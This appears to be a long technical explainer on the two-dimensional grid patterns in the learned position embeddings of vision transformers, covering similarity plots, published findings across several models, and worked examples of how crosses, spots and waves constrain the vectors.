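# Two-dimensional grid patterns in the position embeddings of vision transformers

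## Patches, position embeddings and the similarity plot

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a collection of small square patches. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design, which takes the transformer, a network built for text, and feeds it patches instead of words. The transformer has no built-in information about where in the image each patch came from, so the design adds a position embedding to each patch. This embedding is a vector of numbers that depends only on the patch's position.

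Training adjusts the numbers in each position embedding from random starting values. The network looks up each embedding by a single patch index, not by separate row and column numbers. Yet after training, patches in the same row, in the same column or close together often have similar embeddings, and a plot of these similarities looks like a small map of the image.

### From an image to a list of vectors

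Patches of 32 by 32 pixels divide a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 7 rows and 7 columns, or 49 patches. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels divide it into 14 rows and 14 columns, or 196 patches. Purdue University's *Notebook 4*, a set of course notes, gives these as the typical sizes. In general, an image of height H and width W, with patches of side P, yields N = HW/P² patches, so halving the side quadruples the number of patches. The rows and columns of patches form the patch grid.

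A transformer takes a list as input, so the grid of patches has to be flattened into one. The patches are usually numbered in raster order, which Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) also call row-major in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*. This order runs left to right along the top row, then along the next row, and so on down. If rows, columns and patches are all counted from 0, the patch in row r and column c of a 14-column grid is number 14r + c. Patch 20 is in row 1, column 6. The patch to its right is number 21, but the patch directly below it is number 34. Patches 13 and 14 are consecutive in the list but on opposite sides of the image, at the right end of the top row and the left end of the next. Recovering the grid from these numbers requires knowing that each row holds 14 patches.

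Each patch is a block of pixel values. With three colour channels, a 16-pixel patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix E, which turns every patch into a vector of fixed length D (768 in the "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 1,024 in "Large"). All patches share the one matrix, so the resulting vector reflects what the patch contains and nothing about where it was. Position comes in at the next step, and the full input to the first layer is

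$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{x}_1\mathbf{E};\ \mathbf{x}_2\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}_N\mathbf{E}] + \mathbf{E}_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds the pixel values of patch i, and the semicolons stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix. The first row, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}}$, is the class token, an extra learned vector that belongs to no patch. The network computes its final answer from the state of this token after the last layer. The table of position embeddings, $\mathbf{E}_{\text{pos}}$, has N + 1 rows of length D, one for each patch and one for the class token. The network adds this table row by row, only once, before the first layer. Patch 20 of every image therefore receives the same position vector, whatever its content.

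### The embedding table

PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer*, a widely available implementation, stores the position embeddings in a single trainable array. For the Base model with 16-pixel patches, the array has 197 rows of 768 numbers, or 151,296 of the model's about 86.6 million parameters. It initially holds only random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Training then adjusts these numbers like every other weight, in small steps that reduce the model's error.

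The code doesn't specify that patches 20 and 34 are vertical neighbours, or that patches 13 and 14 are far apart. The patch numbers are only labels, and numbering the patches column by column would work just as well. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that at initialisation the position embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional position, and that the model has to learn all spatial relations from scratch. The designers put the grid in by hand only when cutting the image into patches and, if the table is later resized for images of a different resolution, during that resizing.

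Position vectors can also be fixed in advance rather than learned. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) gave each word a fixed position vector made of sine and cosine waves. They also tried learned vectors and got nearly identical translation results. The fixed waves vary smoothly with position, so neighbouring positions have similar vectors by design. In a learned table, any similarity between neighbours has to come from training.

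### Why attention needs position information

Each layer of the network has two parts. A small feed-forward network processes each vector separately, using the same weights for all of them. Attention is the only part that moves information between patches.

Attention works as follows. Three learned matrices turn each patch's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of one patch's query with the key of every patch, which gives a score for each pair. A function called softmax converts one patch's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The patch's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight, so a patch draws most heavily on the patches whose keys best match its query. With the input vectors as the rows of a matrix X, the whole operation is

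$$\text{Attn}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_q)(XW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) XW_v$$

where $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are the three learned matrices and d is the length of a query. Real models run several such operations side by side in each layer, under the name of heads.

This formula does not include a patch's index. If the patches have no position embeddings and are shuffled, each patch keeps its query, key and value, and each pair keeps its score, so each patch gets the same weighted sum as before. Only the order of the list changes. In symbols, a permutation matrix P changes the queries Q to PQ and the keys K to PK, so the score matrix S becomes $PSP^\top$. Softmax works along each row and preserves that form. When the result is multiplied by the shuffled values PV, $P^\top$ and P cancel, which gives Attn(PX) = P Attn(X).

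Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance. It extends from one attention operation to the entire network because the feed-forward parts apply the same function to every vector. In *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023), Xu, Xiang and colleagues proved a broader version that also covers the backward pass, which computes the weight adjustments during training, and tested it on ViT, BERT and GPT models.

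Without position embeddings, a classifier would give exactly the same answer for a photograph of a face and the same photograph with its 196 squares scrambled, because the class token collects a weighted sum over the patches, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe such a model as treating its input as a "bag of patches", and they trained one to measure how much accuracy it loses. They scored the models by fitting a linear classifier to the frozen network's output, using five labelled images for each ImageNet class. Their Base model with 16-pixel patches reached 61.4% without position embeddings and 64.2% with them. They call the gap large, and it is large compared with the differences they found between ways of encoding position. But the model reached most of its score without position embeddings, so position information evidently improves ImageNet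 classification only modestly.

Adding a position embedding breaks the symmetry, since the same content in another place now produces a different input vector. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, multiplies out the attention score to see where the added vector ends up. If patch i enters as content $\mathbf{c}_i$ plus position $\mathbf{p}_i$, the score between patches i and j splits into four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The last of these is

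$$\mathbf{p}_i W_q W_k^\top \mathbf{p}_j^\top$$

If the product $W_q W_k^\top$ were the identity matrix, this term would be the dot product of the two position embeddings, and positions with similar embeddings would attend strongly to one another. In a trained model the product is some other matrix, and a vision transformer also rescales each vector before attention, so the split is only approximate. The similarity of position embeddings is therefore of interest because of its connection to attention, but a similarity plot does not show attention itself.

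### Building the similarity plot

The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0, for vectors at right angles, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. For example, if the position embeddings on the 7 by 7 grid had three numbers each, the position in row 3, column 5 might have the embedding (1, 2, 2), and its right-hand neighbour in row 3, column 6 might have (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8 and each has length √9 = 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. Doubling the second vector to (4, 2, 4) doubles both the dot product and that vector's length, so the similarity doesn't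 change. An embedding of (2, −2, 1) would have similarity 0 with the first vector.

To make the standard plot, one takes the trained table, drops the row for the class token and computes the cosine for every pair of positions. A 7 by 7 grid gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 values, and a 14 by 14 grid gives 38,416. On the 7 by 7 grid, each position's 49 values form a heatmap called its similarity map, where each cell shows the cosine between that position and the cell's own position. In the example, the map for row 3, column 5 has the value 0.89 in the cell at row 3, column 6.

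The last step is to arrange all the maps on a grid of the same shape, with the map for the top-left position at the top left. *Source code for osc.viz.embeds*, a plotting script, does all this in a few lines. It reshapes the matrix of cosines into an array with four indices (row, column, row, column) and draws one heatmap for each position. The first published plot, by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, has 49 of these maps.

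Some features of the plot appear for any table of position embeddings, trained or not. Every position has similarity 1 with itself, so each map has one cell at the maximum. The plot is also symmetric, so the 0.89 appears again in the map for row 3, column 6. The person drawing the plot chooses the layout of rows and columns, and only the values come from the network, so the feature to look for is an orderly shape in those values.

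Before training, the position embeddings are independent random vectors of D numbers. Their cosine similarities average 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√D, or roughly 0.04 for D = 768. Each map therefore shows one bright cell on an almost uniform background. A bright row, a bright column or a halo around the chosen position would be far outside what random vectors produce.

*Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) draws the same comparison as a single image of 196 by 196 cells, with the positions in raster order along both sides. Vertical neighbours are 14 places apart in that order, so their similarity shows up as stripes parallel to the main diagonal, 14 cells away from it. This layout makes a row or column of the grid much harder to pick out. The paper also uses plain dot products, so a long vector looks brighter than a short one pointing the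 same way.

### Parameters and internal vectors

A similarity plot of this kind describes the model's parameters. The table of position embeddings is the same for every image once training has finished, so one can draw the plot without showing the model an image. In contrast, each patch's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, depends on the image.

Cosine similarities between these internal vectors need more careful interpretation, because neighbouring patches of a photograph often look alike. Two adjacent squares of blue sky would produce similar internal vectors even in a model with no position information. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) control for this by shuffling the patch contents but not the position embeddings, so that any remaining spatial structure must come from position. The position embedding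 table needs no such control, but an orderly table does not prove that the later layers use that order.

The two-dimensional pattern is a property of vision transformers with learned tables of position embeddings, such as the original model. Mannes and colleagues note that recent models have moved to rotary position embedding, which rotates the queries and keys by angles set by row and column instead of adding a position vector. These models have no table of position embeddings to plot.

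In those models, neither the sequential patch numbers nor the random starting values contain the pattern, so its origin needs explaining. It is also not obvious what a bright row or column in a similarity map implies about the vectors behind it, or whether the model relies on them. Resizing adds a practical problem, because a table trained on a 14 by 14 grid has no vectors for the 24 by 24 grid of a 384-pixel image. New vectors have to be computed from the old ones, and the result depends on how the learned vectors vary from one position to the next.

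## What similarity plots of trained models show

A position table's random starting values produce no pattern in its similarity plot, as an example in *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026) shows. Plots of trained tables, which researchers have drawn for several models since 2020, look very different.

### The first plots

Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the first plot from ViT-L/32, their Large model with 32-pixel patches, which has 24 layers and a 7 by 7 patch grid. Closer patches tend to have more similar embeddings, a property known as locality. Patches in the same row or column also have similar embeddings, so the map for a chosen position shows a cross through it. On larger grids, Dosovitskiy and colleagues sometimes also saw the similarity rise and fall in waves across the map.

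Locality and crosses are easy to confuse on a small grid because a patch's nearest neighbours lie in its own row and column. Comparing cells at about the same distance from the patch distinguishes them. Counting from 0, the centre of the 7 by 7 grid is row 3, column 3. The cell at row 3, column 6 is 3 cells away in the same row, and the cell at row 5, column 5 is about 2.8 cells away on a diagonal. The diagonal cell would be slightly brighter if similarity depended only on distance, but in a row-and-column pattern the cell in the same row is clearly brighter.

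Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that the table learns the two-dimensional layout of the image, and that this is why building the layout in by hand brings no improvement. They had tested a version with one learned vector of length D/2 for each row and one for each column, where each patch's position embedding is its row and column vectors joined end to end. This version scored 64.0% in the test where the ordinary table scored 64.2%.

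Dosovitskiy and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. Position information of any kind added less than 3 points in this test, so two embedding tables of quite different quality could produce almost the same score. They also suggest that a 14 by 14 grid is small enough that any method can easily learn its spatial relations.

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also compares similarity plots from models trained with different hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose before training, and finds that the specific pattern depends on these settings. It doesn't link any one setting to a particular feature of the plots, but its training recipes differ in several ways. ViT-L/32 was trained for 7 passes through JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million images. On the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it was trained for 300 passes, with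 five times the learning rate and three times the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The ImageNet recipe also included dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training. Dropout was applied in several places, including directly after the position embeddings were added.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't specify which dataset the model in the first plot was trained on, so readers can't link the crosses in that plot to a particular training setup.

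Language models offer a clearer example of a training recipe affecting a similarity plot. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) compares the position embeddings of several text models by cosine similarity. In BERT, nearby positions have similar embeddings, but the plot has an obvious gap at position 128. BERT's developers trained it first on sequences of length 128 and then on sequences of length 512, so the positions after the first 128 were trained only in the second stage. GPT-2's embeddings form regular waves in the same comparison, unlike BERT's.

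### Other models with 14 by 14 grids

DeiT is a vision transformer that its developers trained only on ImageNet, with stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting) than the original vision transformer. In *Learning from Synthetic InSAR with Vision Transformers*, Bountos, Michail and Papoutsis (2022) used DeiT-Base to look for signs of volcanic unrest in satellite radar images, and plotted the cosine similarities of its position embeddings on the full 14 by 14 grid. Similarity is high between close positions, low between distant ones, and higher within a row or column. They note that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reached the same conclusions.

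Bountos and colleagues started from published DeiT weights and trained the model for 5 more epochs, or passes, on 25,000 synthetic radar images. They don't specify whether the plot shows the weights from before or after this step. The additional training was short, about 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so the pattern very likely dates from the original training on photographs. The plot is therefore good evidence that the cross appears in a second model trained with a different recipe, but weak evidence that training on radar images alone would produce one.

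Gosthipaty and Paul made their single-image plot from a Base model with 16-pixel patches, trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the smaller ImageNet. The plot has a bright main diagonal, with others repeating at regular intervals. Gosthipaty and Paul interpret the repetition as a sinusoidal function, essentially similar to the fixed sine and cosine waves that Vaswani and colleagues designed for text.

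The repetition has a simpler explanation than a wave. Raster order returns to the same column every 14 places, so if a patch resembles those in its own and nearby columns more than those far to its left or right, similarity peaks every 14 places along the list, even if it only falls with distance on the grid. The diagonals therefore confirm that vertical neighbours are similar. Evidence of a wave would require plotting the values on the patch grid and finding that similarity falls with distance and then rises again.

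*Region-Aware Pretraining for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Kim, Angelova and Kuo, 2023) plots the same grid for models trained on images with captions. Nearby patches again had similar position embeddings, but in the baseline model, patches at opposite ends of the image also had similar patterns.

### Single pixels and image blocks

All of these models divide the image into patches, so they have only 49 or 196 positions to learn. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) set a harder version of the problem in *Long Range Arena*, a set of tests for transformers with long inputs. They converted the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10 to greyscale and fed them to a small 3-layer transformer one pixel at a time. The model thus had 1,024 position embeddings, and the full plot has 1,024 maps of 1,024 cells each.

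The closer two pixels are, the more similar their position embeddings. Tay and colleagues observed that the embeddings preserve closeness better along the vertical axis than along the horizontal axis. The model receives the pixels in raster order, so horizontal neighbours are consecutive and vertical neighbours are 32 places apart. If the learned similarities were a by-product of this numbering, the embeddings should preserve closeness better along the horizontal axis.

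The same model also learned 256 vectors for the brightness levels, which it received as unrelated symbols. Close levels again have more similar vectors, but the vectors only partly reflect the order from dark to bright. The model is weak, with 69.5% accuracy on its training images and 42.4% on new ones, so its position table may be a poor guide to what a well-trained pixel model would learn.

Tay and colleagues also found that accuracy rose to 61.7% when they added two-dimensional relative position embeddings, which depend on the offset between two pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had seen no gain from a built-in grid, and suggested that the choice of method matters less for patches than for pixels. The 19-point gain here is consistent with that suggestion, and also with the embedding table having captured only part of the layout. But relative embeddings also make it easier to treat an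 object in the same way wherever it appears, which may explain some of the gain.

A related plot appeared a year before the vision transformer, in *Position Focused Attention Network for Image-Text Matching* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019). The paper's network matches pictures with sentences. A separate detector finds 36 regions in each picture, and the network describes each region's position using a 16 by 16 grid of blocks. Each block has a learned vector of 200 numbers, which the network looks up by a single index. A region's position vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of the 15 blocks that overlap it most.

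To check for locality, Wang and colleagues computed one value per block, its average similarity to the blocks directly next to it. Their measure for two vectors **a** and **b** was

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ is the average distance between all the block vectors. Two vectors at exactly this average distance score about 0.61, and closer ones score more. Adjacent blocks turned out to be similar in most cases. Some blocks near the centre had lower values, while many near the edges had high ones, and Wang and colleagues guessed that the corners of pictures tend to look alike.

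This plot can't show a cross because it includes only pairs of blocks that touch. Its locality is also less surprising than a vision transformer's. A region usually covers several adjacent blocks, so their vectors are added together and training tends to push them in the same direction. In a vision transformer, each patch receives only one position embedding, so neighbours' embeddings are never added together in this way.

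### The image encoders of LLaVA and InternVL

LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-2.5 are vision-language models, which produce text from images and text, and each contains a vision transformer with a learned position table. The table in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 577 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, one for the class token and 576 for a 24 by 24 grid. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inspected the tables of LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B with t-SNE, which plots each vector as a point in two dimensions. They coloured the points first by grid row and then by column. Distinct rows and columns appeared in both models, which they took as confirmation that each embedding encodes its own row and column.

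How much this confirms depends on how t-SNE works. For each vector, it converts the distances to all other vectors into probabilities of being a neighbour, with closer vectors getting higher probabilities. It computes similar probabilities for the dots on the page, then moves the dots to make the two sets match as closely as possible. The method is therefore designed to preserve which vectors are near each other, but distances on the page need not match the original ones.

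*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that you can't always tell from a t-SNE picture how strongly the data are grouped. Adding the same amount to every squared distance between different vectors leaves the possible t-SNE pictures unchanged. For example, suppose embeddings from the same row have a squared distance of 1, and embeddings from different rows have a squared distance of 3. Adding 20 gives 21 and 23. The larger squared distance was three times the smaller and is now only about 10% greater, yet both data sets can produce exactly the same picture. Random noise in each embedding has roughly this effect when the vectors have many dimensions, because it adds a similar amount to all the squared distances.

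The LLaVA and InternVL plots are still evidence of a layout. The method receives only the vectors, without their row and column numbers, so dots from a random table would be unlikely to sort by row or column. The construction that Bergam and colleagues use also preserves the order of the distances, so nearest neighbours remain nearest neighbours. The plots don't show whether two embeddings from the same row are nearly identical or only slightly more alike than any other pair, but a matrix of cosines would show this directly.

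Bergam and colleagues also cite earlier work that found t-SNE better at showing separate clusters than continuous surfaces. A patch grid is closer to a surface, since row 5 should lie between rows 4 and 6. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the vectors onto the directions in which they vary most, is a simpler alternative. *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* applies PCA to an untrained table, which appears as a shapeless cloud. That plot is a useful baseline for a PCA plot of a trained table, and a t-SNE plot of a trained table could likewise be compared with one of an untrained table.

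### What recurs and what varies

The main cases differ in input, size and method of plotting:

| Source | Model and grid | Measure | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | ViT-L/32, 7 by 7 | Cosine | Locality, rows and columns |
| Gosthipaty and Paul | ViT-B/16, 14 by 14 | Dot product | Repeating diagonals |
| Bountos and colleagues | DeiT Base, 14 by 14 | Cosine | Locality, rows and columns |
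| Tay and colleagues | Pixel transformer, 32 by 32 | Cosine | Locality, stronger vertically |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 encoder, 24 by 24 | t-SNE | Distinct rows and columns |
| Wang and colleagues | Image-text network, 16 by 16 | Gaussian of distance | Locality, weaker at some central blocks |

The most consistent pattern is locality, meaning that nearby positions have similar embeddings. It appears with patches, pixels and blocks, with labelled and captioned images, and in both large and small models. The one partial exception is the baseline of Kim and colleagues, in which positions at opposite ends of the image also have similar embeddings, though nearby positions remain similar.

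Crosses are less common. They appear clearly in ViT-L/32 and DeiT, and the t-SNE plots of LLaVA and InternVL are consistent with them. Tay and colleagues don't mention a cross in the pixel model, but this is weak evidence that there isn't one, because all of these descriptions come from people reporting what they noticed in a figure.

Waves are rarer still, and the only direct report of them in a vision transformer is a remark by Dosovitskiy and colleagues about larger grids. Grid size may partly explain this. A row of 7 cells leaves little room for the similarity to fall and rise again, so a slow wave looks like a plain decline with distance. A row of 14 or more cells can show a full cycle.

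The balance between the two axes varies too. The pixel model has a bias toward the vertical axis that does not appear in the published descriptions of the patch models. This bias could come from the small images, the short and unsuccessful training, or chance. No other model in the table is similar enough to the pixel model to identify the cause by comparison.

These cases cover only a small part of the models with learned position tables. None of the models was trained on images alone, without labels or captions, and none of the comparisons changes only the training data. The article by Gosthipaty and Paul also examines DINO, which was trained on unlabelled images, but it shows a position plot only for the supervised ViT-B/16. Their companion code can load DINO and DeiT and includes a notebook for plotting position embeddings, so other people may well have made such plots without publishing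 them.

### What a plot can't settle

Most of the plots come from a single training run. Another run with the same settings would produce a different table of embeddings, because it would start from different random values and use the images in a different order. Locality has appeared in so many models that chance can't explain it. A detail that appears in only one plot, such as the vertical preference in the pixel model, could be particular to that run. Averaging the maps from several runs would show which details are stable.

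The colour scale can also hide a real pattern or exaggerate a faint one. Suppose that, on a 14 by 14 grid, the 13 other patches in a row have an average cosine of 0.1 with the chosen patch. For random vectors of 768 numbers, an average over 13 cells would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.01, so chance would be very unlikely to produce this row. Yet the row would be hard to see on a colour scale from −1 to 1, while it would form a bright bar on a scale from 0 to 0.2. Automatic scaling doesn't solve the problem, because the chosen position always has a similarity of 1 with itself, which stretches the scale to 1.

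A figure that prints only a few similarity maps may show the tidiest, since even a 14 by 14 grid has 196 of them. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022) avoids this by printing the maps of all patches for a model trained on rearranged CIFAR-100 images. Numbers would help more than additional pictures. For example, a paper could report the average cosine similarity at each grid distance, separately for pairs in the same row, pairs in the same column and all other pairs. These averages would measure locality, crosses and any preference for one axis without depending on a colour scale.

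A similarity plot of the position embedding table shows what enters the first layer, but later layers may not keep the grid pattern. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) isolates the part of each patch's internal vector that depends on position, layer by layer, in a supervised ViT-B/16. Along the three directions of greatest variation, the 14 by 14 layout collapses quickly with depth, and by the middle layers the positions lie along an effectively one-dimensional curve. These are only three of 768 directions, and the rest of the vector could still hold the grid. But the result shows that a pattern that is clear in the table can be much less clear in later layers, so only experiments that alter the position information and measure the effect can establish whether the model relies on it.

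## What each pattern implies about the vectors

A similarity map can show a cross, a round spot or a wave, and each shape limits how the position embeddings can be arranged. One way to find these limits is to compute the maps that simple vectors produce. Unless a source is named, the derivations and numbers below are original worked examples, not measurements.

### Row plus column, or row times column

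Suppose every row of the patch grid has its own vector of length 1, every column has one too, and all the row vectors are at right angles to all the column vectors. Let each patch's embedding be the sum of its row vector and its column vector. The dot product of two embeddings then has four terms, but the two that mix a row vector with a column vector are 0. This leaves the similarity of the two rows, a, plus the similarity of the two columns, b. Each embedding has squared length 2, so

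$$\cos = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Two patches in the same row have a = 1, so their similarity is at least 0.5 unless b is negative. The same is true within a column, so the map shows a cross.

The embedding could instead be the tensor product of the two vectors, which lists every number of the row vector **u** multiplied by every number of the column vector **v**. The dot product then splits into two factors:

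$$\sum_{i,j} u_i v_j\, u'_i v'_j = \Big(\sum_i u_i u'_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_j v'_j\Big) = ab$$

These embeddings have length 1, so the cosine is also ab. If b is 0, the similarity is 0 even for two patches in the same row.

For example, let the similarity be 0.6 between adjacent rows, 0.2 between rows two apart and 0 beyond that, and likewise for columns. (It can't drop straight from 0.6 to 0, because no five vectors in a row could have those dot products.)

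| Other patch | Row similarity | Column similarity | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same row, next column | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Same row, distant column | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Diagonal neighbour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Next row, distant column | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Distant in both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives a bright centre with four long arms, and the product gives a spot without arms. In a 7 by 7 grid, the sum gives the centre cell a similarity of 0.5 with the cell three columns away in the same row and 0.2 with the cell two rows and two columns away. The product gives 0 and 0.04 for the same two cells.

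The spot is round if similarity along each axis follows a Gaussian curve. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) shows that multiplying one-dimensional Gaussians gives a single Gaussian of the straight-line distance. If similarity is instead multiplied by 0.6 with every step, the spot is a diamond with its corners on the chosen row and column, which can look like a short cross. The diamond and the sum are easy to tell apart further out. Ten columns away in the same row, similarity is 0.006 for the diamond but still 0.5 for the sum.

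Li, Si and colleagues (2021), in *Learnable Fourier Features for Multi-Dimensional Spatial Positional Encoding*, plotted both shapes for fixed position vectors. Joining a sine-and-cosine vector for the row to one for the column gave a cross, with similarity falling much faster diagonally than along the axes. Waves running across the grid in random directions gave a round spot, which they preferred because similarity then falls at the same rate in every direction. Their method did better than separate row and column tables at generating small images, but it also passes the waves through a small trained network that can change the shape, so the result doesn't establish that a spot is better than a cross.

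Joining a row vector and a column vector end to end is a special case of adding them, in which each vector is zero in the positions the other occupies. The two-dimensional variant that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested has this form. *Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) also uses separate learned tables for rows and columns, but adds full-length vectors. These row and column vectors need not be at right angles to each other, although unrelated vectors with hundreds of numbers usually nearly are.

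### From a cross back to the vectors

A product of row and column similarities can also produce a cross, so a cross doesn't prove that a learned table has the sum form. If both similarities level off at 0.5 instead of falling to 0, the product is 0.5 along the arms and 0.25 in the far corners.

The arms can be used to predict the rest of the map. For any cell, let x be the map's value in the chosen row at that cell's column, and y its value in the chosen column at that cell's row. The cell's value should be x + y − 1 under the sum and xy under the product. These predictions are close near the chosen patch (0.6 and 0.64 when x and y are both 0.8) but differ more far away (0 and 0.25 when both are 0.5), so the distant corners are the best place to tell the sum from the product.

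If all the similarities fit the sum rule, then each embedding, once all are scaled to equal length, is the sum of a row vector and a column vector. Moving from column 2 to column 9 therefore adds the same vector in every row. On a 14 by 14 grid, these embeddings occupy at most 28 dimensions, 14 for the rows and 14 for the columns, while embeddings with a product form can occupy all 196. Resizing by bilinear interpolation also preserves the sum form, because it averages the row vectors and the column vectors separately.

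A real table could mix the two forms by using some dimensions for each, much as Duvenaud and colleagues combine sums and products with adjustable weights. Averaging the two columns in the table above gives 0.7 for the next patch in the row, 0.25 for a distant one and 0.48 for a diagonal neighbour, which is still a cross but with fainter arms.

Mannes and colleagues found that four vision transformers with learned position embeddings store row and column in separate features early in the network. This is some evidence for the sum form over a pure product, but it concerns the models' internal vectors, not the table of position embeddings.

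The arms can also differ in brightness. If the row vectors make up 70% of each embedding's squared length, a distant patch has similarity 0.7 in the same row but only 0.3 in the same column, so similarity depends more on vertical than horizontal position. This could explain the vertical preference in the pixel model of Tay and colleagues, but the published plot alone isn't enough to confirm it.

### If the table contained only raster order

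The patches enter the network as a numbered list, so one might expect a table to reflect only that numbering. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) uses the term "adjacency pattern" for vectors that become less similar as their numbers get further apart. It studies text transformers in which each word can attend only to itself and earlier words, and shows that this restriction produces the pattern even before training. A standard vision transformer has no such restriction, so it can't produce the pattern in the same way.

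The pattern is still a useful comparison. Suppose a grid has 14 columns and similarity is multiplied by 0.6 with each step in the patch numbering. Patch 20 then has similarity 0.6 with patch 21, on its right, but only 0.6¹⁴, or about 0.0008, with patch 34, which is directly below it and 14 steps away. The similarity map for patch 20 therefore shows a short horizontal dash.

A slower decline would widen the dash into a band covering several rows. But the patch directly below would still be less similar than every patch in the chosen row, because its number differs by 14, while numbers within a row differ by at most 13. The pattern therefore can't be a cross with a bright vertical arm. Patches 13 and 14 would also have similarity 0.6, despite being on opposite sides of the image.

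The vision transformer T2T-ViT-7 uses fixed sine and cosine position vectors computed from the patch number alone. In *Position Embedding Needs an Independent Layer Normalization*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) mapped the similarities between one central position and the others on the 14 by 14 grid. Horizontal positions could be told apart in the map, but vertical ones could not.

Yu and colleagues then gave the position vectors their own layer normalisation, which rescales each vector and multiplies each of its numbers by a learned factor. In the second layer, the resulting map was clearly two-dimensional. The learned factors probably gave more weight to waves that repeat about every 14 positions. A wave that repeats exactly every 14 positions has the same value all the way down a column, so this would make vertical neighbours similar. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 71.69% to 71.88%,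 so the clearer map brought little benefit in this model.

### Waves and negative values

The simplest vectors that produce a wave have two numbers. If position x has the embedding (cos ωx, sin ωx), the dot product of positions x and y is

$$\cos\omega x\cos\omega y+\sin\omega x\sin\omega y=\cos\omega(x-y)$$

Each vector has length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is also their cosine similarity. It depends only on the distance between the two positions. With a wavelength of 8 columns, the similarity is 1 at distance 0, about 0.71 at distance 1, 0 at distance 2 and −1 at distance 4. It returns to 1 at distance 8.

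The sum and product forms give different wave patterns. If the wavelength is 8 patches along both rows and columns, a patch four columns away in the same row has similarity 0 under the sum and −1 under the product. A patch four rows and four columns away has similarity −1 under the sum and +1 under the product.

Real embeddings can contain many wavelengths at once, in which case the similarity is a weighted average of cosines, as Li, Si and colleagues derive for waves in any direction. These cosines all equal 1 at distance 0, but further away their phases diverge and they tend to cancel. A mixture of many wavelengths can therefore produce a single bright peak, while one dominant wavelength produces visible waves.

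The reverse also holds in an idealised case. If similarity depends only on distance around a ring, each row of the similarity matrix is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves, so the principal components of the embeddings are waves too. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) make this argument for word embeddings, such as those of the twelve months. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) applies it to representations of numbers, and notes that a matched sine and cosine pair traces a circle.

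A row of patches has two ends, unlike a ring. For an exponential decline along an open line, Karkada and colleagues still obtain sines and cosines, but their wavelengths no longer fit into the line a whole number of times.

Principal components can be wave-shaped even when the similarity map isn't. Suppose 14 positions form a ring and their similarity falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 3.5 positions. By the formula of Karkada and colleagues, the second-slowest wave has roughly a third of the slowest wave's variance, and the third-slowest has about a seventh. Yet similarity falls with distance all the way to the opposite side of the ring. PCA plots of a position table can therefore show smooth curves only because nearby positions are similar.

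The algebra applies to any vectors whose similarity depends only on distance. A learned position table may not meet this condition, because training could affect patches at the edge of the image differently from those in the centre.

### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2, a text model, has a learned table of embeddings for 1,024 positions along a line. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to the smallest model's table. Three of the 768 dimensions explained about 90% of the variance, and the positions formed a helix in those three, with the first and last positions as outliers. Of nine GPT-2 models, only the largest one from OpenAI lacked a clear helix.

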